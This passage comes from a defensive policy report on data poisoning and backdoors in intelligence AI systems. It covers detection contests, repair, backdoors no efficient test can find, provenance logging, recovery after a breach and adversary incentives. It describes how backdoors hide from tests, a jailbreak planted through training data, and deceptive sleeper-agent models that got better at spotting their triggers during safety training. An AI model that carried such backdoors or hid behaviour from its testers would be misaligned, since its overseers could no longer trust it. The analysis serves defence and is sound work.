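These scores are impressive, but teams using the same method got very different results. In the February 2021 image round, three teams used trigger inversion and scored 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61. The method also assumes the trigger is small and always looks much the same, so it can fail if the trigger is, for example, a colour filter over the whole picture.

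Detectors were also fitted too closely to the models used to develop them. When evaluators ran detectors from one image round on models from another, most did considerably worse. None of the detectors built for the third round worked well on the fourth, although both rounds involved classifying images. One team's later detectors carried over better. Moving from images to text took substantial new work each time, because software cannot adjust a word by a tiny amount as it can a pixel. Other detectors were sensitive to training details such as how fast the model had learned or the number of passes through its training set. A supplier may not disclose these details, and an attacker could choose them to confuse the detector.

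Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, though the advantage was less consistent on a final set of models the evaluators had held back. An agency could combine detectors from different teams fairly easily.

### Natural trojans

Some clean models look trojaned. A classifier whose training pictures of cows nearly all include grass may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker could then use grass as a trigger without touching the training data. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans, or natural vulnerabilities.

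To find clean models that might have an exploitable weakness, the evaluators looked for those that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged as poisoned. These candidates made up 4 to 14 percent of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds, and 1 to 3 percent in the other three. They had often received more adversarial training, which is meant to make a model harder to fool with altered inputs. Protecting a model against such inputs may therefore make it look more suspicious. The evaluators caution that they had not proved that the training caused the misjudgements, or that every candidate had an exploitable weakness.

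In another experiment, the researchers searched for patches that would make traffic-sign classifiers give a wrong answer. They succeeded about as often with clean models as with trojaned ones. The trojaned models stood out mainly because small patches on the sign itself occasionally worked extremely well.

One exploratory analysis, close to intelligence work, examined a classifier that sorted pictures of places into categories, including military facilities. The classifier's performance on military facilities was markedly different for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. An adversary that discovered such a weakness could plan its activities around it without poisoning anything.

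False alarms matter more outside a contest because trojaned models are presumably rare there. In one of the programme's image datasets, 144 of the 288 models had trojans. Suppose instead that an agency checks 1,000 purchased models, of which 10 have trojans, with a detector that catches 90 percent of trojans and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models. It flags 9 trojaned models and 99 clean ones, so only about one in twelve flagged models has a trojan. That is enough evidence to ask for a closer examination, but not to accuse a supplier of sabotage. If a flagged model turns out to have a natural trojan, the agency still has a good reason to repair it.

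### Removing a trojan

An agency that has spent millions on a model will want to repair it. The programme judged repairs by a measure called fidelity, which multiplies the share of the attack that the repair eliminates by the share of ordinary accuracy that it keeps:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 90 to 18 percent and accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, its fidelity is 0.80 × 0.947, or about 0.76. For clean models, the first factor is set at 1, so a repair that reduces a clean model's accuracy also gets a lower score.

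Repairs worked well on image classifiers. One method, which corrects the model's internal signals as it processes each picture, scored above 0.9, while deleting suspicious parameters scored 0.52. The better method was trained on a large set of similar models, half of them trojaned.

The best repair that Reese and colleagues report for language models scored 0.52, and triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time. Another repair lowered that figure to about 40 percent, but it also reduced the models' score on a multiple-choice knowledge test to 25 percent, about what guessing would produce. Even after a successful repair, an agency cannot be sure that a model is clean. Safety training can also make the unwanted behaviour harder to find. In Hubinger and colleagues' experiments with deliberately deceptive language models, this happened when adversarial training sometimes taught the models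 to recognise their triggers more precisely.

### Large language models

Reese and colleagues describe large language models as a security crisis that makes traditional detection methods obsolete. Their claim seems to conflict with the results of the programme's 2024 language-model round, in which four teams achieved perfect scores.

But the models in that round were easy to detect, because each trigger had to work more than 95 percent of the time for the model to qualify, and a trojan that strong leaves clear traces. When the evaluators ran the four top detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing. Only 12 such models were available, so the exact scores are imprecise. In an earlier question-answering round with smaller models, less reliable triggers lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

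A trigger that works only part of the time can still be useful to an attacker. A foreign service whose ships pass a poisoned system hundreds of times might be satisfied if the system misreports a third of those passes, and the lower rate could make the backdoor harder to detect.

The verdict also depends on the number of possible triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five, and trying a billion a second would take around ten million years. Trigger inversion narrows the search by following hints in the model's calculations, but those hints are less helpful for text than for images. A trigger might also be an idea or the direction of a conversation, with no fixed wording to reconstruct. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of American code and the name of a particular company. If the developer's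 tests never include that company, the backdoor stays dormant.

The word "obsolete" is nevertheless stronger than the programme's measurements justify, as they did not cover models with more than about 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or AI agents. They show that detection can work on smaller language models with strong, simple triggers, but not how well it would work on the systems agencies now use.

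Some of the programme's later work suggests two other detection methods. The first uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal signals as it processes text. The probes could recognise trojan behaviour, usually best in the early and middle layers, but how well they worked depended on how the trojan had been planted. The second method trains several new "student" models to imitate the suspect model and measures how far they differ from it. A poisoned original tends to differ from its students in ways a clean one does not, so this method needs far fewer reference models. Both methods require access to the model's parameters, so an agency could use them on a model it owns or can download, but not on one that a company offers only through a website.

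### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even better detectors may never catch every backdoor. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets larger.

Their first result concerns a tester who can run inputs through the model and see its outputs, but cannot examine its parameters. The attacker adds a hidden component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature. If it does, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, the model behaves exactly as before. The attacker uses a secret key to sign an input, which takes only tiny changes to it. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor, and this is assumed to be impossible in a reasonable time. The security of much online banking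 depends on the same assumption.

The second result is stronger because it holds even when the tester can examine every parameter, but it covers only certain simple kinds of models, which start from a layer of random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution with a hidden pattern, then trains the model normally. Distinguishing them from numbers drawn from the usual distribution would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, though nobody has proved it.

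In both cases, the attacker builds or trains the model, so the proofs apply to a dishonest supplier. They mean that passing every available test cannot prove that a supplier's model has no backdoor. They do not show that someone who can only slip false documents into a training set could plant an undetectable backdoor. Ordinary backdoors can still be detected, as TrojAI's results show.

This seems to conflict with the Conformal Separability Test, which is supposed to catch any effective attack. But Goldwasser and colleagues' tester has a suspect model and no trigger, while the Conformal Separability Test uses a second model trained on clean data and a picture that already contains the trigger. An agency that cannot certify a classifier in advance can still run a trusted one beside it and investigate when the two disagree about a ship. The trusted classifier may be less accurate, and many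 of the disagreements would then be its own mistakes.

Defenders can also disable a trigger without finding it. One TrojAI team blurred each picture slightly before classification, because many triggers are fine, sharp patterns that blurring destroys. Blurring could make the classification of satellite images less accurate, since the details that distinguish one class of frigate from another may be just as fine.

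## Tracing where data came from and recovering after a breach

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people and programs have done to it. It lets an agency check whether a file has changed since it arrived, even if the change looks too ordinary for a detector to flag. Agencies can protect that record with cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and an append-only log.

### From intake to training

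SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a hash, a code of 256 ones and zeros. Changing the arrival day in a port record from Wednesday to Tuesday changes about half of those digits. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so an agency that stored the hash when it received a file can recompute it a year later to check whether the file has changed.

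A digital signature protects against an intruder who can replace both a file and its stored hash, which a hash alone cannot do. The signer has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone can have. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file. The intruder can compute a new hash for an altered file but cannot sign it without the private key. A certificate from an authority that both sides trust shows who owns the public key.

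The intruder could still delete a signed file, or swap it for an older version with a valid signature. An append-only log, a list to which staff can add entries but not change or remove them, reveals both. Each entry gives the file's hash, the signer and the time. Software also computes a running code h for each entry from the entry itself and the code before it, using the hash function H:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), entry n)

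Changing entry 500 changes its code, h(500), and therefore h(501) and every later code. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute all these codes, so another organisation needs to keep copies of recent ones for comparison.

For a satellite picture, the process would go like this:

1. Software checks the satellite company's signature, computes the picture's hash, signs it for the agency and adds an entry to the log.
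2. A contractor crops the picture and labels the ship "tanker". The contractor signs the new picture and its label together, and a second entry links them to the original.
3. An engineer chooses 50,000 labelled pictures for a training set. Software lists their hashes and hashes the list, which gives a single code for the whole set, and the engineer signs it.
4. Just before training, software recomputes every hash, verifies the signatures and certificates, and compares the log with the outside copies. If any check fails, training does not start.
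5. After training, software logs the model's own hash next to the code for its training set.

The last step costs almost nothing, and after a breach it lets staff look up which models learned from which pictures.

### What the joint guidance asks for

Joint guidance that NSA and its partners issued in May 2025 recommends that organisations sign a dataset when they take it in, and that anyone who later revises the data sign the revision. Cropping or flipping a picture counts as a revision if the organisation keeps the result, which then needs its own entry. Before each training run, staff should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, they should abort the training and audit the whole database. The guidance also recommends quantum-resistant signatures, because a quantum computer could be used to forge many of the signatures now in use.

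NSA wants an append-only database "where feasible" but accepts that organisations may have to delete old material. An agency can meet both needs by deleting the file and keeping its hash in the log. If damaged data aborts the training, an intruder can easily cause delay by damaging a single file. The delay is tolerable for a classifier that the agency retrains every few months. If the agency retrains daily during a war, it will need to have the last verified version ready.

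Content credentials are cryptographically protected notes attached to a picture or other file, recording who made it, with what tools, and how it was edited. According to the guidance, they do not show whether the content is true. For example, a camera could attach a valid credential to a photograph of an inflatable decoy tank. Many genuine pictures have no credentials, and websites often strip them out, so a missing credential is only weak evidence of forgery.

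Suppliers should certify that they know of no compromised data, and ideally also describe their filtering methods and provide test results. The methods and results seem more useful than the certificate because a customer can examine them. The NSA advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot check it properly. An agency that buys a commercial language model still relies on such data, but leaves the checking to the developer.

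### Which rules are binding

The joint guidance is only advice. In announcing it, NSA (2025) "encouraged" the Defense Department, its contractors and the operators of national security systems to adopt it. Some binding rules exist, but they cover only parts of the procedure.

Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires intelligence agencies to track the provenance of their AI systems, list their models in a central registry, and keep data traceable from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable". Its policy section does not mention hashes or signatures. The directive also exempts free public AI tools from most of its rules if an agency uses them unmodified. The 2026 intelligence authorization act narrows that gap by applying the agencies' AI policies to public models on classified systems, according to Carahsoft's *Intelligence Authorization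 Act FY26* (2025). Those policies must also cover how agencies document outside tools and artificial training data, and how they track linked systems when a model changes, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*.

Congress gave the Pentagon more specific orders in December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days and a report on current practice by August 31, 2026. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework that covers data poisoning and insider threats, which the department must make binding on contractors. The section treats the data used to develop a model as part of the technology, so it could well apply to labelling companies.

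Section 1513 sets no deadline for finishing the framework, and it directs the Pentagon to build on existing schemes such as its cybersecurity certification for contractors. The Pentagon suspended the second phase of that certification in July 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. A separate framework for assessing AI models, including security requirements, is due in June 2027, according to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025). Congress could revise these provisions in the next defense act, but had not passed that act by mid-November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

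Two narrower rules took effect in autumn 2026. Since September 8, Pentagon software teams have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This rule covers programming, not intelligence analysis. Since October 19, companies that sell language models through the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, have had to vet their subcontractors and report changes and incidents, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). This clause mainly protects the data the government puts into a model, not the data the model was trained on.

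None of these rules appears to require an intelligence agency to sign data at intake or check signatures before training.

### Unchanged is not the same as true

The intelligence community's definition of data integrity, which NSA quotes, covers both how far people can trust the data and, for data in transit, whether anybody has changed it unexpectedly. Hashes, signatures and logs can show only that nobody has changed the data since it was signed.

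Signed hashes work well against an intruder who alters a stored port record. The altered file no longer matches its hash, so a check finds it and staff can restore the original. Published hashes protect web datasets against split-view poisoning in the same way. But hashes only help if someone checks them, and the guidance calls for that check before a training run. Adding documents to a retrieval system involves no training, so it would not trigger the check. To protect an analyst's answers, the software would have to check each document when it enters the index and again when a search returns it.

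Signatures and hashes can't detect data that was already false when the agency collected it. If a tanker broadcasts a false position and the company that receives the signal signs it, the signature will be valid and the hash will match. The signature can then mislead analysts who read "verified" as "true". For web pictures, NSA suggests trusting a picture and its caption only when the same pair appears on many sites. That makes an attack harder, but the Pravda network already has many sites, and honest sites copy from each other. Provenance records are more useful after someone exposes the false position, because staff can use them to find everything else that came from the same ship or company.

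A thief with a contractor's private key can produce valid signatures on false labels. Suppose the contractor has signed 100,000 labels at 400 a day, and a thief had the key for the last ten days. If the agency knows when the theft happened, it needs to recheck only the 4,000 labels from those ten days, because the log fixes the order of the entries. Without a log, the thief could have backdated false labels, and all 100,000 would be in doubt. If the key is kept in hardware that signs files without releasing it, a thief can sign labels only while they have access to the device.

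An insider who is authorised to sign labels doesn't need to steal a key. A bribed labeller can label a warship as a tanker and sign it, and the log will record a valid entry. The log also keeps the labeller's name, which should deter some people. An agency can require a second signature from a randomly chosen colleague. If one of the labeller's 19 colleagues is an accomplice, a given picture will go to the accomplice about 5 percent of the time. The second signature doesn't help if colleagues sign without looking at the picture, and it roughly doubles the work, so an agency might require it only for warships and other rare categories.

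### Describing sources for human readers

Intelligence agencies had rules for judging sources long before they used language models. The two main directives date from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*.

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires a numbered endnote wherever a judgment depends on a source. The endnote should cite the most original source available, which helps guard against circular reporting. A brief "source descriptor" explains what affects the source's quality, such as its access to the information, its motives, its age, or possible deception. The directive also strongly encourages a summary of which sources matter most and which meaningfully support or contradict each other. Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, requires analysts to separate what a source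 reported from their own assumptions and conclusions, and to express probability in fixed terms, such as "likely" for 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" for 80 to 95 percent.

Neither directive uses letters or numbers to grade sources. A prose description is harder for software to use, but it can include more detail. For example, a port official may be an excellent source on arrival times but a poor one on cargo, and a single grade would hide that difference.

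A 2024 standard extended the citation rules to AI-generated material and commercial data, Federal News Network reported. It also directs agencies to limit the sharing of unevaluated open-source data. Directive 505 adds that AI systems should, where relevant, let staff comply with the older directives, but it does not explain how.

### Carrying the descriptions into an answer

When a retrieval system cuts a report into passages, a descriptor at the top is easily lost. The software would have to attach the descriptor and the original source's identity to every passage. The agency would also have to sign the descriptor so that an intruder could not change it unnoticed.

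The language model must then link each sentence of its answer to the passages it draws on. Ordinary software should copy the descriptors from the signed record, because the model could drop a warning or invent a reassurance if it wrote them itself. A separate check should confirm that the cited passage supports the sentence. The system should mark any sentence without a passage as unsourced, because material the model learned in training has no descriptor.

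Combining sources is harder. Suppose one document gives a tanker's new name and is 90 percent likely to be right, while another gives the position of a ship with that name and is 70 percent likely to be right. If the two are independent, the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 percent. In the terms of Directive 203, the tanker's position is "likely", but a model that copied the wording of the more reliable document would call it "very likely". When two documents support the same claim, the system must determine whether they share an origin, and signatures cannot reveal a shared origin that the publisher concealed.

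### Thirty days of write access

Suppose an intruder had write access for 30 days to an agency's store of 600,000 public documents, to which software adds 5,000 a day. The intruder altered 40 documents and used an employee's stolen account to add 25 false ones, out of 900 that the account filed that month. In the same month, agency staff made 3,000 legitimate corrections, the agency trained four models on material from the store, and analysts used the system for 400 reports.

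The agency has a clean backup from the day before the intrusion. In one version of the scenario, it also has a signed log on a separate system that the intruder never reached, and the software records which passages it retrieved for each answer.

| | With the log and retrieval records | With only the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that people must examine | 900 | About 153,000 |
| Models to retrain | 2 | 4 |
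| Reports to check | 12 | 400 |

With the log, software can recompute every hash, find the 40 altered files without anybody reading them, and replace them with copies that match the logged hashes. The legitimate corrections can stay because they have valid signatures. People have to read only the 900 documents from the stolen account, which takes 75 hours at five minutes each.

With only the backup, staff can compare old and new versions, but they have to judge each of the 3,040 differences. They have no clean copy of the 150,000 documents that arrived during the month. Reading them all would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of one person's work. Staff could download many again or ask vendors for new copies, but web pages change and people delete posts. The simplest solution is to discard all the documents from that month. If the agency keeps backups for only two weeks, even that is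 impossible, because every backup could contain the intruder's changes.

The logged training sets show that two of the four models used an altered file or material from the stolen account. Without those logs, the agency would have to assume that all four did. If the agency saved a version of each model from before the intrusion, it can retrain from that version instead of starting over. The retrieval system needs only a new index. Any model later fine-tuned from an affected one is also affected.

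Finding the affected reports depends more on the retrieval records than on the log. In this example, the retrieval records show that 12 reports used a suspect passage. Without these records, an agency has to recheck all 400 reports or rely on their citations, some of which an AI assistant may have omitted.

The intelligence community already has a procedure for withdrawing bad reports. Under ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards and Procedures for Revised or Recalled Intelligence Products* (2020), an agency issues a "substantive recall" when it has serious doubts about a report's accuracy, source or reasoning. Every agency must be able to find its own reports that repeat or rely on the recalled one, and must promptly warn the readers of those reports. ODNI still lists the memorandum in its *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums*, with a notice that the community's policies are under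 review.

These rules cover intelligence products, but not models, training sets or search indexes. An agency could recall a report correctly and a chatbot could still quote it the next day. The remedy may be fairly simple, because ODNI's *Revision Recall* already defines a machine-readable format for recall notices. Software could use it to remove a recalled report from the index and list every model trained on it. Chatbot answers that an analyst read but never put in a report would still be missed, because chats aren't recalled, but the agency could use retrieval records to identify whom to warn.

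All this assumes that the agency knows when the intrusion started and that the intruder could not alter the log. After the November 2026 breach of the open-source system, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quoted a source as saying that "no other systems are currently at risk". It is not public whether the agencies have a log that could show that the breached system's own data is intact.

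### Tracing an error back to its data

A log can show which files a model was trained on, but not which of them caused a particular error. The most direct test is to remove one file, retrain the model and see what changes.

The false records are easy to find in the one-parameter model of tanker tracking gaps, which learned an average of 5 hours from 98 genuine gaps averaging 4 hours and two false ones of 54 hours. Removing one false record lowers the average to about 4.5 hours, while removing a genuine 4-hour record raises it to 5.01, so the false record has about 50 times as much influence. If the attacker had instead used 33 false gaps of 8 hours, they would be harder to find, because each would have only three times the influence of a genuine 4-hour gap and the same influence as a genuine 8-hour one.

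Nobody can retrain a language model once for every document. In 2017, Koh and Liang showed how to estimate the result without retraining, using a tool from statistics called an influence function:

influence ≈ − g(answer) · C⁻¹ · g(item)

Here g(item) describes how the error on a training item changes as each parameter changes, and g(answer) describes how the error on the suspicious answer changes. C describes how the total training error curves around its minimum. A large negative result means the item pushed the model towards that answer.

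C has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would contain about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers, so researchers approximate it. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation on language models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023, but they searched only part of the training data. They found that any single passage usually had only a small effect on an answer, so an investigator should expect a list of candidate passages to read rather than a single source.

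Backdoors in classifiers may be easier to trace. In 2022, Shan and colleagues started from a single misclassified input, repeatedly grouped similar training items, and ruled out the groups that the error did not depend on. In tests on image and malware classifiers, they found at least about 97 percent of the poisoned items and wrongly flagged very few clean ones. An agency could use such a method after a painted ship fooled its classifier, but it would need the training set, and someone would first have to notice the error.

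### Removing the influence of bad data

Retraining without the poisoned items is the surest way to remove their influence, if the agency has found them all. But retraining is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods, called machine unlearning.

An agency can reduce the retraining needed after a breach by preparing in advance. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed training many models on separate shares of the data, as in the voting defence against poisoning. If 40 pictures turn out to be poisoned, an agency with 1,000 models has to retrain at most 40 of them. The method has the same drawbacks as the voting defence.

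Other methods adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain items. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several of them in 2024 on poisoned image classifiers and language models. None reliably removed the effects of the poison, even when the researchers specified exactly which items to remove and allowed ample computation. These methods may still be adequate for their more common purpose, deleting personal data.

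Investigators will rarely have a complete list of poisoned items. Goel and colleagues found in 2024 that most methods, including full retraining, work only if somebody has identified most of the corrupted data. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest why a partial clean-up can fail. In those experiments, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor but 100 did not, so an agency that deleted 50 of the 250 and retrained could well end up with the same backdoor.

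## Whether adversaries would choose data poisoning

A foreign intelligence service that could poison an agency's data might still decide that it had better uses for its time and access. The case for treating poisoning as a serious threat to intelligence systems rests on five premises:

1. A state can get false data into a system that analysts use.
2. The false data survives cleaning and later training.
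3. Its effect is useful and predictable enough to plan on.
4. The tampering stays hidden until the state needs it.
5. Poisoning serves the state better than the alternatives do.

A conclusion can be doubtful even if each of its five premises is likely. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about a third (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). But a state can pick its targets, so the premises only have to hold for some systems.

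Hershkovitz accepts almost the whole argument. He calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and wants those who run intelligence and defence systems to assume that some of it will happen. His main reason is cost, since an attacker can often do damage cheaply while the defender must spend heavily to detect it, verify the data and restore the system. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study done with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, gives a more measured assessment. It finds that military AI creates no vulnerabilities "fundamentally new in kind" compared with existing cyber risks, although the consequences grow as commanders depend on it more.

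These two positions are compatible, because a threat can be practical without being new. It is harder to determine whether a state would choose poisoning over the older methods it already has.

### Getting false data in

An outsider has little control over what happens to planted data. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning web training data a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot know whether the data will pass the filters or influence the model as intended. Most of the data for later training is private, so an attacker usually needs an insider to reach it.

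Spraying takes few resources, though, and it has apparently worked at least once. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. He worked alone and had no access to the company. His task was easier than a spy's would be, though, because anyone can question R1 to see whether the text has had an effect.

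If a developer trains on users' feedback, outsiders may also be able to poison a public chatbot by prompting it for slanted answers and giving those answers "thumbs up" ratings. For a retrieval system, one false document in the store it searches may be enough. The premise therefore seems fairly safe for systems that take in public material, but much less safe for a training set that an agency builds from its own secret images, because the state would have to recruit someone with access.

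### Surviving the next model

Agencies change models often, and a backdoor in an old model is useless once analysts have stopped using it. Let s be the chance that a backdoor survives each change of model. After n changes, the chance that it is still there is

P(still there) = s^n

An agency that changes models twice a year makes four changes in two years. If the attacker reached a single contractor's fine-tuning set once, the backdoor might have a 30 percent chance of surviving each change, and so less than a 1 percent chance of surviving all four. If the poison sits on web pages that every developer keeps collecting, the chance might be 80 percent per change, or 41 percent over all four. Nobody has measured these rates for real systems, but the backdoor is clearly much more likely to last in the second case.

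Labelled pictures are expensive, so an agency that retrains its ship classifier will probably add new pictures and keep the old ones, including any false ones. False documents in a retrieval system also remain there when the agency changes models.

So this objection is strong against a backdoor in one particular model but rather weak against poisoned sources. A state could also add new poisoned data before each round of training, but each addition would give somebody another chance to catch it.

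### Planning on the effect

A navy can fire a new missile at a target hulk and measure the damage, but it cannot easily test a backdoor in another country's classifier. If it sent out one ship painted with the trigger and no patrol aircraft came, the reason might be the backdoor, bad weather or a lack of interest.

A backdoor that usually works may still be too unreliable to use. Suppose a commander wants ten warships to pass unreported, using a trigger that works on each of them 90 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten get past in only 35 percent of cases. The trigger also has to defeat all the other sensors, or at least the classifiers that process their data.

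Cyber operations in general have had similar problems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations and that most have had only tactical uses. He expects AI to change this, mainly by easing the shortage of human experts, which has limited results more than any other factor.

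One reply is that attackers can test their forgeries beforehand. Agencies use commercial language models, so a foreign service can buy access to similar ones and connect them to a document store filled with its best guess at the agency's files. It would still have to guess how the agency fine-tuned its models and what questions analysts ask.

The other reply is that many aims do not require precision. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should covertly poison its adversaries' military AI. He says corrupted training data may make misidentification statistically more likely, but rejects the claim that it will "ensure misidentification". He thinks raising the likelihood is enough, because an enemy that distrusts its targeting software may hesitate or go back to slower human methods.

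The premise that adversaries would choose data poisoning seems right for some purposes, but it is much stronger for slow, statistical effects than for the surprise attack people tend to imagine. If a state's smuggling tankers make 500 voyages a year, raising the share that analysts miss from 10 to 20 percent gets 50 more voyages through, and it doesn't matter which ones. A commander with a single fleet to hide cannot rely on averages like that.

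### Staying hidden

An attacker who waits risks discovery, because the agency may test the model with a new detector or an employee who knows about the operation may defect. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, but note that exposure would harm their diplomatic relations and might provoke retaliation. States also have a limited supply of undisclosed software flaws for breaking into networks, and may not want to use one for data poisoning.

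On the other hand, the victim may notice the effect of poisoning without recognising the cause. The Atlantic Council points out that complex AI systems also fail by accident, which makes foreign interference hard to identify. An agency whose chatbot has already made up a cargo is likely to assume that the next false report of a cargo is also the chatbot's error.

That ambiguity protects the attacker, but it can also make a crisis more dangerous. *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a RAND Europe study for the British Foreign Office published in September 2026, examines how attacks on military and infrastructure AI could affect strategic stability, roughly the condition in which rival powers see little reason to strike first. It considers credibility, escalation, trust and attribution. It finds that research has focused on the effects of AI that works, with little attention to what happens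 when somebody disrupts it, and that proposals for governing military AI rarely cover such disruption.

Poisoning could affect each of the four. A government's threat to respond to a missile launch loses credibility if rivals believe its warning software is corrupt. If an agency discovers a backdoor during a crisis, it may conclude that the other side has been preparing for war, and escalate. Allies who trusted the agency's reports may stop acting on them. And if nobody can establish where the false data came from, the government may blame the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack.

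It is uncertain how far such an attack would escalate a conflict. The Atlantic Council study expects escalation to depend on the damage done rather than on whether AI was involved. By that standard, a poisoned shipping estimate might bring only a protest, while a poisoned target list that led to deaths could bring a military response. But the study also finds that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for misperception, which a hidden attack creates. A cautious state might therefore avoid poisoning a rival's nuclear warning system, because it could be the first to suffer from a false alarm.

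### Reading or writing

An intruder who stays undetected in an agency's network can usually learn a great deal, for instance from records of analysts' searches. Altering files puts that access at risk, because investigators can trace a changed document to the account that changed it.

Whether tampering is worthwhile depends on how much sooner it would end a spy service's access. If the service has a 1 percent chance each month of losing access when it only reads documents, and a 5 percent chance when it also alters them, its access lasts an average of 100 months in the first case (1/0.01) and 20 in the second (1/0.05). The tampering would have to be worth more than the 80 months of reading lost, and a few false port records probably would not be.

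If the service expects a war next month to end its access anyway, it has little to lose by tampering, which raises the chance of losing one last month of reading from 1 to 5 percent. The value of spying is therefore a good reason to expect little tampering in normal times, but it does not rule out tampering in a crisis. It also does not deter people who publish false pages on the open web, because they have no secret access to lose.

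### Decoys and forged documents

Older forms of deception may achieve the same result for less money. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, investigated attacks meant to hide objects from the Pentagon's AI. They found many of them infeasible in practice, because the attacker has to know too much about the system and has no realistic way to deliver the attack. Ordinary techniques were often cheaper, more practical and more effective. The study predates most military use of language models and does not cover false documents.

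Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert in which ordinary techniques deceived sensors and AI-assisted targeting. One side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side's artillery revealed its positions by firing at the decoys, and it lost more than half of its fire units. Chinese companies sell equipment for this kind of deception, including full-size inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts.

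Decoys are also easier to test than poisoning, because an army can photograph its own inflatable tanks from its own satellites and see whether they look real. Decoys also work on human analysts, as do forged documents. The Atlantic Council study describes people as more vulnerable than the data, algorithms or computers, so a spy might do better to deceive an analyst directly.

However, poisoning a widely used model can affect every agency that uses it, whereas a decoy works only where someone has placed it. An adversary could also use both methods together. Conti suggests combining corrupted training data with camouflage and decoys, so that a modest bias in the classifier makes the physical deception more convincing.

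Forging documents is hardly an alternative to data poisoning, because a forgery can itself be data poisoning, as when a foreign service forges a port record so that an agency's retrieval system will find it. The service can use the skills it has always used, and the forgery may also deceive a person who reads it. Comparing the resources each method requires therefore gives an adversary a strong reason not to build an elaborate backdoor into a classifier, but if anything it favours planting documents.

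### What Chinese and Russian officers write

Chinese military authors openly discuss corrupting an opponent's data. In May 2025, the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, described "counter-AI warfare" as attacks on data, algorithms and computing power, ideally all at once. According to Defense One, the attacks on data include feeding in junk data, inserting corrupted examples, and using coatings and emitters to give one vehicle the radar, heat or engine vibration signature of another. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists data pollution and backdoors among its methods.

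Chinese forces are known to practise more traditional deception. Besides the exercise at Zhurihe, Defense One describes a drone regiment whose pilots had to sort real targets from fake ones in August 2023. These drills involve decoys and are not evidence that China has poisoned a foreign training set or document store. Chinese officials also see themselves as possible victims. Lan (2025), in *AI*, reports that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, issued a public warning about AI that included the risk of data poisoning.

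Russian military writing on AI seems less ambitious than Chinese writing. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) compared Chinese and Russian publications from 2014 to October 2024. It found that, in the Chinese view, winning a future war requires manipulating the opponent's algorithms, data and minds. Russian authors mostly fit AI into existing theories of information warfare. But they value cheap, indirect ways to counter a stronger opponent's technology, and poisoning would suit that preference well.

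Some Russian work comes closer to the subject. In *Battlefield informatization*, Tikhanychev considers how to control an enemy by deliberately distorting information about one's own troops and aims, an old idea in Russian military thought. In *Моделирование сценариев деструктивного воздействия на целостность моделей машинного обучения* (roughly, "Modelling scenarios of destructive effects on the integrity of machine-learning models"), Менисов and Ломако (2025) of the Mozhaisky Military Space Academy in St Petersburg forecast how attacks on such models could spread. They present the forecasts as a threat model, so the purpose is presumably defensive, but an attacker could also use them.

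The Chinese texts are decent evidence of interest in data poisoning but weak evidence of capability. Military journals are an uncertain guide to operations because officers often publish ideas that their commanders never adopt, and commanders keep their best plans secret.

### Proposals to poison the other side

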